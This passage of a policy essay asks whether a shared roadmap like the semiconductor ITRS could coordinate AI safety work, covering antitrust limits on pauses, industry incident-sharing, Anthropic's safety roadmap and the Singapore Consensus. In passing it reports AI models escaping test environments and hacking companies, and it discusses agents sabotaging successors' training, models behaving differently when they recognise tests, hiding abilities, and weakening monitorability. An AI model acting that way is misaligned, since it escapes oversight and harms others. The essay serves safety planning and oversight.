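| Developers sign separately with one auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | It may still work as a joint limit on output, but the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Felstead would amend the research law to permit temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers. For sharing information, he would copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange data on cybersecurity threats. The antitrust agencies could also replace the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines would have needed changing anyway. One of their safe zones covered only partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, so it would do little for the leading AI developers.

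In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI developers a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support this kind of legislation.

The best objection is that companies have long used safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. One antitrust expert makes this point in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Another respondent cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Most respondents opposed an exemption for AI companies but welcomed official guidance. Critics think AI companies are also using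 safety as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

Events in September 2026 gave both sides some support. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so fear of the law evidently hadn't stopped them. But on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed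 to slow down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and cites the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The objection is much stronger against agreed pauses than against shared tests or warnings, which don't keep any product from customers. Official guidance would help with tests and warnings, although it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A pause is legally safer if a government orders it, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits. The legal risk of a published AI roadmap would fall somewhere between that of an agreed pause and that of shared tests or warnings. Unlike the ITRS, a roadmap that delayed capabilities until safeguards were ready would give a plaintiff a written schedule for limiting output.

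### How far cooperation has gone

The Frontier Model Forum is the main standing body for cooperation among AI developers. Felstead's 2025 paper lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They support a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information among members. It has published very little about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell how much information the companies share. Outside the forum, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models in 2025 and published the findings. They tested only models that were already public, although an early warning would be most useful for unreleased ones.

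In August 2026 an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, members would report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to legal and security limits. The Frontier Model Forum has never published deadlines of this kind. The exchange would also look for recurring failures and publish advice on them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which helped to draft the proposal. These incidents prompted much of the concern, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance.

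On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed, that newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them, and that both would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to make public. They didn't name the affected algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they won't publish their methods.

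Of the three, this statement comes closest to what the ITRS did. Two rivals announced a common need and a date, and kept the technical details to themselves. But their case was unusually easy because the replacement standards already existed, so the ITRS would have coloured it white or yellow. Many AI safety problems would be red, and a joint announcement about them would have no ready solution to recommend.

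### China and the five regions

The ITRS had sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, some of which had been bitter rivals. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988, ten years before Japan was invited to help write the roadmap. Flamm, who worked on the policy of opening up as a Defense Department official, says the American industry's recovery was critical to winning political support for that policy. The United States also had a practical reason to cooperate, since some of the best toolmakers were abroad. Opening up took work, as the first international effort changed more than half of the previous year's figures.

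Mainland China, now the main rival of the United States in AI, was not among the five sponsors. Amodei wants the two governments to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Shared suppliers gave the ITRS regions a reason to plan together, but in AI the United States is trying to deny China access to those suppliers. A hardware roadmap would therefore be among the hardest to extend to Chinese developers, even though it is the easiest kind for American developers to write.

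Incident reports look easier to share across that divide, because neither side would have to reveal its training methods or buy from the other's suppliers. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline deals with past incidents, while the five regions agreed on what they would need up to fifteen years ahead.

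## Whether a shared roadmap speeds progress, and what that means for safety

In the 1990s, chipmakers began introducing new generations of chips faster than their roadmap scheduled. If the roadmap caused the acceleration, a similar roadmap for AI capabilities could leave less time to prepare safeguards.

### From three-year nodes to two

Until the mid-1990s the industry introduced a new node about every three years. SEMATECH set out to cut the interval to two years. The 1994 NTRS still had nodes three years apart, but chipmakers reached 250 nanometres a year ahead of that schedule, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year interval. Transistor density roughly doubles with each node, so over twelve years it grows about 16-fold with three-year nodes and 64-fold with two-year nodes.

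The economist Flamm looked for the effect in quality-adjusted prices, meaning the price of a given level of performance. He calculated these average changes per year:

| Product | 1991–1995 | 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM memory | −8% | −53% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Optoelectronics | +3% | −10% |

He attributes about half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to other causes, chiefly better designs. He attributes one-sixth to one-third of the manufacturing half to the industry introducing a new node every two years instead of every three, so the faster schedule accounts for about 8% to 17% of the whole fall. If those shares apply to the compound rate of decline, prices would still have fallen by 55% to 59% a year without the faster schedule, instead of 62%.

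Flamm thinks this understates the effect of better manufacturing. Smaller transistors also switch faster, and cheap transistors encourage new designs, but his method attributes both gains to design.

The roadmap's own effect may have been smaller. The 8% to 17% is the contribution of faster nodes, whatever caused them, and competition might have produced some of them anyway. Flamm raises this explanation himself, even though his part in opening SEMATECH to foreign firms gave him some reason to think well of the roadmap. He argues that competition was intensifying around the world and that introducing new technology sooner was a logical response. He adds that tougher competition among microprocessor makers may have cut their profit margins, which would lower prices without any technical progress.

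The order of events fits the competition explanation fairly well, since companies beat the 1994 schedule before any edition of the roadmap set a faster one. The last two rows of the table also fit, because prices began to fall much faster even for power transistors and optoelectronic parts, which don't generally need the newest manufacturing process. On this evidence, the roadmap probably helped chipmakers speed up, but it was one cause among several and perhaps not the largest.

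### Forecasts that people act on

A roadmap can speed up an industry by changing what companies expect of one another. A toolmaker that expects its customers to need a machine in a certain year starts work on it. Chipmakers then plan factories around that machine, and each of these commitments makes the date more likely to be met. Flamm writes that even before the roadmap, companies followed Moore's law because they expected their competitors to, whether or not that pace was the most profitable. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Khan cites several historical studies that reach the same conclusion.

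*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, applies this idea to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. It argues that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may bring AGI forward, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared dates could also help safety researchers and regulators coordinate. But forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. The argument that forecasts affect the pace of progress is plausible, but it rests on the chip example and not on any measurement of AI forecasts' effects.

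AI developers already publish dates that could speed progress as a shared roadmap might. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic offers this as a reason to have safeguards ready by then. Investors and rivals can also read the forecast, and rivals have a reason to hurry if they believe it.

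AI doesn't seem to need a shared roadmap to advance quickly, since progress accelerated in 2026 without one. Flamm's argument for coordination applies best where a new product depends on many suppliers finishing their parts at the same time, as a new chip process does. An AI developer does much more of the work in-house, including choosing the data and the training method. A common schedule would therefore probably speed up progress in AI models less than it did in chips, except for the hardware and electricity that developers buy from others. It could also help developers who are behind by showing them what the leaders think is feasible.

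### Why chipmakers couldn't slow down

Many chipmakers would have liked to return to the old pace of one node every three years. Every node required heavy spending on research and factories, and a two-year cycle left less time to recover it. The roadmap's editors kept scheduling a return to the three-year cycle, as in the 2001 edition, but it hadn't happened when Flamm's paper appeared in 2009.

A published roadmap date can speed up an industry because no firm wants to be later than the rest, but a later date gives no firm a reason to wait. If one firm introduces a new node every three years and its rival every two, then after six years the rival is one node ahead and can fit twice as many transistors in the same area. If both slow down, neither loses ground and both save money, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its customers. The roadmap was not binding, so each firm had to allow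 for the chance that its rivals would keep going.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies much the same reasoning to AI. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore makes a conditional promise to delay development. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a promise can slow only a developer that knows it is well ahead, and a close race would rarely have one.

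The chip precedent isn't conclusive, because chipmakers wanted to slow down to protect their profits, and no government had a reason to make them. Governments might well have a reason to slow AI. A roadmap could then set out which safeguards developers need before they go further, but the law would enforce the slowdown.

### Anthropic's safety roadmap

A roadmap could instead cover safeguards alone, with no schedule for capabilities. Anthropic published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks and dropped the earlier implication that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its own progress. Anthropic hopes that the published goals will make its departments coordinate, which is Moore's self-fulfilling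 prophecy on the scale of one company. These were the main goals in October 2026:

| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Propose how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
| Safeguards | Investigate attempts to misuse its models with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
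| Policy | Publish a framework for targeting the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| Alignment | No dated goal | – |

The latest target date in Anthropic's goals is less than nine months after the October update, while the ITRS covered the next fifteen years. The format is otherwise closer to the ITRS than anything else an AI company has published. Several goals even include how confident Anthropic was of reaching them, which partly serves the same purpose as the ITRS's colours.

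Anthropic also keeps an archive of finished and abandoned goals, and how well each one went seems to have depended on whether its success could be measured. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met this goal almost three months early. An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. It took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks or months.

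The alignment goal, due on 1 October, had no comparable measure of success. Anthropic had planned to check its training data against its published principles for the model and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly. It did some of both, but tested the arguments less extensively than intended. It stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October it retired the goal, saying it needed to think about which alignment goals are most effective. Anthropic deserves credit for making all this public, but alignment, the most important of the four areas, no longer had a goal with a date.

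Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause, they write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They came to view it somewhat more favourably, partly because the roadmap lets outsiders see what the company is working towards and how far it has got. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest the company could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending for each goal. The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and thinks the policy as a whole contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

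The ITRS wasn't binding either, but a chipmaker that misled toolmakers about its needs would have received the wrong machines. A developer that sets itself easy safety goals faces no such penalty. A shared list would help, because other companies would have to agree that a goal was worth setting. Anthropic's policy does include a separate, undated column of safeguards that the company recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following alone.

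Other companies might still join in. Williams and Freund count 11 that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises and leave out the roadmap.

### Shared priorities without dates

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the best evidence that rivals can agree on a list of safety problems. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss a draft. The final document covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them once they are in use. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as researchers from leading Chinese institutions, so the list crosses the divide with China that would make a shared hardware roadmap so difficult.

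The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain little by keeping results to themselves, and compares them to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. Its first example is defining risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act. It also recommends better metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention had proved insufficient. It also comes a little closer to the ITRS by distinguishing problems that need research from those whose solutions need to be adopted. For child sexual abuse material, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. For loss of control, it calls for tests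 that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The ITRS committee would probably have coloured the existing child safety methods white or yellow, and the loss-of-control tests red.

A researcher can use either edition to choose a topic, but neither works as a schedule. A company that builds monitoring software can't learn from either how good its product must be in 2028.

### One row for a safeguard

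The missing row can be drafted for a system that monitors an AI company's internal AI agents for sabotage, such as an agent secretly altering how its successor is trained. The threshold and date below come from Anthropic's documents, but the two percentages are invented for illustration.

| Capability threshold | Requirement | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could replace all of a developer's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Monitor catches 99% of serious sabotage attempts and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless tasks | Early 2027 | Red |

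The 99% figure comes from a calculation like those in the ITRS, with the number of tasks corresponding to the ITRS's driver row. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year and attempt serious sabotage in one out of 100,000, or 10 times a year. If the company will tolerate one missed attempt in ten years, the monitor can miss an average of 0.1 a year, so it must catch 99%. False alarms on 0.1% of tasks would give staff about 1,000 cases a year to check. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, the monitor must catch 99.9% of attempts, and staff will have 10,000 false alarms a year to check unless the false alarm rate falls.

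Almost nothing in this row can be measured with confidence. Nobody knows how often agents would attempt sabotage, and if the true rate were one in 10,000, the monitor would have to catch 99.9% of attempts from the start to meet the same tolerance. Researchers can plant fake attempts and count how many the monitor catches, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. A thickness of 1 nanometre is the same in every factory, but a 99% catch rate on one company's planted attempts may be a poor guide to the rate for another company's agents, or for real attempts by the same agents.

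Anthropic also found its earlier thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

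The red in the status column is easier to justify. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

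Engineers knew years in advance roughly when they would need to replace the gate oxide and what the replacement had to achieve. Nobody can yet say when visible reasoning will need a replacement or what that replacement must achieve. A safety roadmap could still include a row for visible reasoning, with "agree on a test" as the first year's requirement. That would be less impressive than a percentage but more honest, and evaluators could start work on it.

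### What a safety roadmap could get wrong

A roadmap that sets dates for solving problems tends to favour problems that people can schedule. Khan draws on the economist Giovanni Dosi's idea that an established technology guides where engineers look for improvements. A roadmap that funders use to set priorities presumably strengthens this effect. The chip industry's low spending on a successor to the silicon transistor fits this account, but companies might have neglected such distant research even without the NTRS and the ITRS.

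Anthropic's roadmap is a small but more direct example. One of its goals was an early study of how the company could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May 2026, when the study was due, Anthropic postponed it to September so that the same people could work on its list of ordinary security improvements. That may well have been the right decision, as Anthropic had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. But it shows how easily work that brings results sooner can displace more speculative work, even when both are on the roadmap. Funders who adopt a safety roadmap should probably reserve some money for work that isn't on it, especially in alignment, where researchers don't yet agree on what to measure.

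Safety research can also advance capabilities. The 2026 Singapore document describes worries about the reliability and security of agents as leading bottlenecks to their adoption, and therefore predicts that safety research will also promote innovation. Better monitoring, for example, would let companies give agents longer tasks and more access. Monitoring is still worth developing, but companies will pay for profitable safeguards anyway, which is a reason to give priority to those with less commercial value, such as ways to detect that a model is hiding an ability.

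A safety roadmap also needs a forecast of capabilities. The row above gives a deadline for the monitor only because it contains a date for automated research, and a date that many developers endorse could encourage them to meet it. The roadmap's editors could leave out the dates and require each safeguard before a given capability arrives, as Anthropic's policy largely does. But then the people building the safeguards would lose the lead time that made the ITRS useful to toolmakers. A range of dates from forecasters outside the companies would be a reasonable compromise, because safety teams could plan around it without turning one date into the industry's target.
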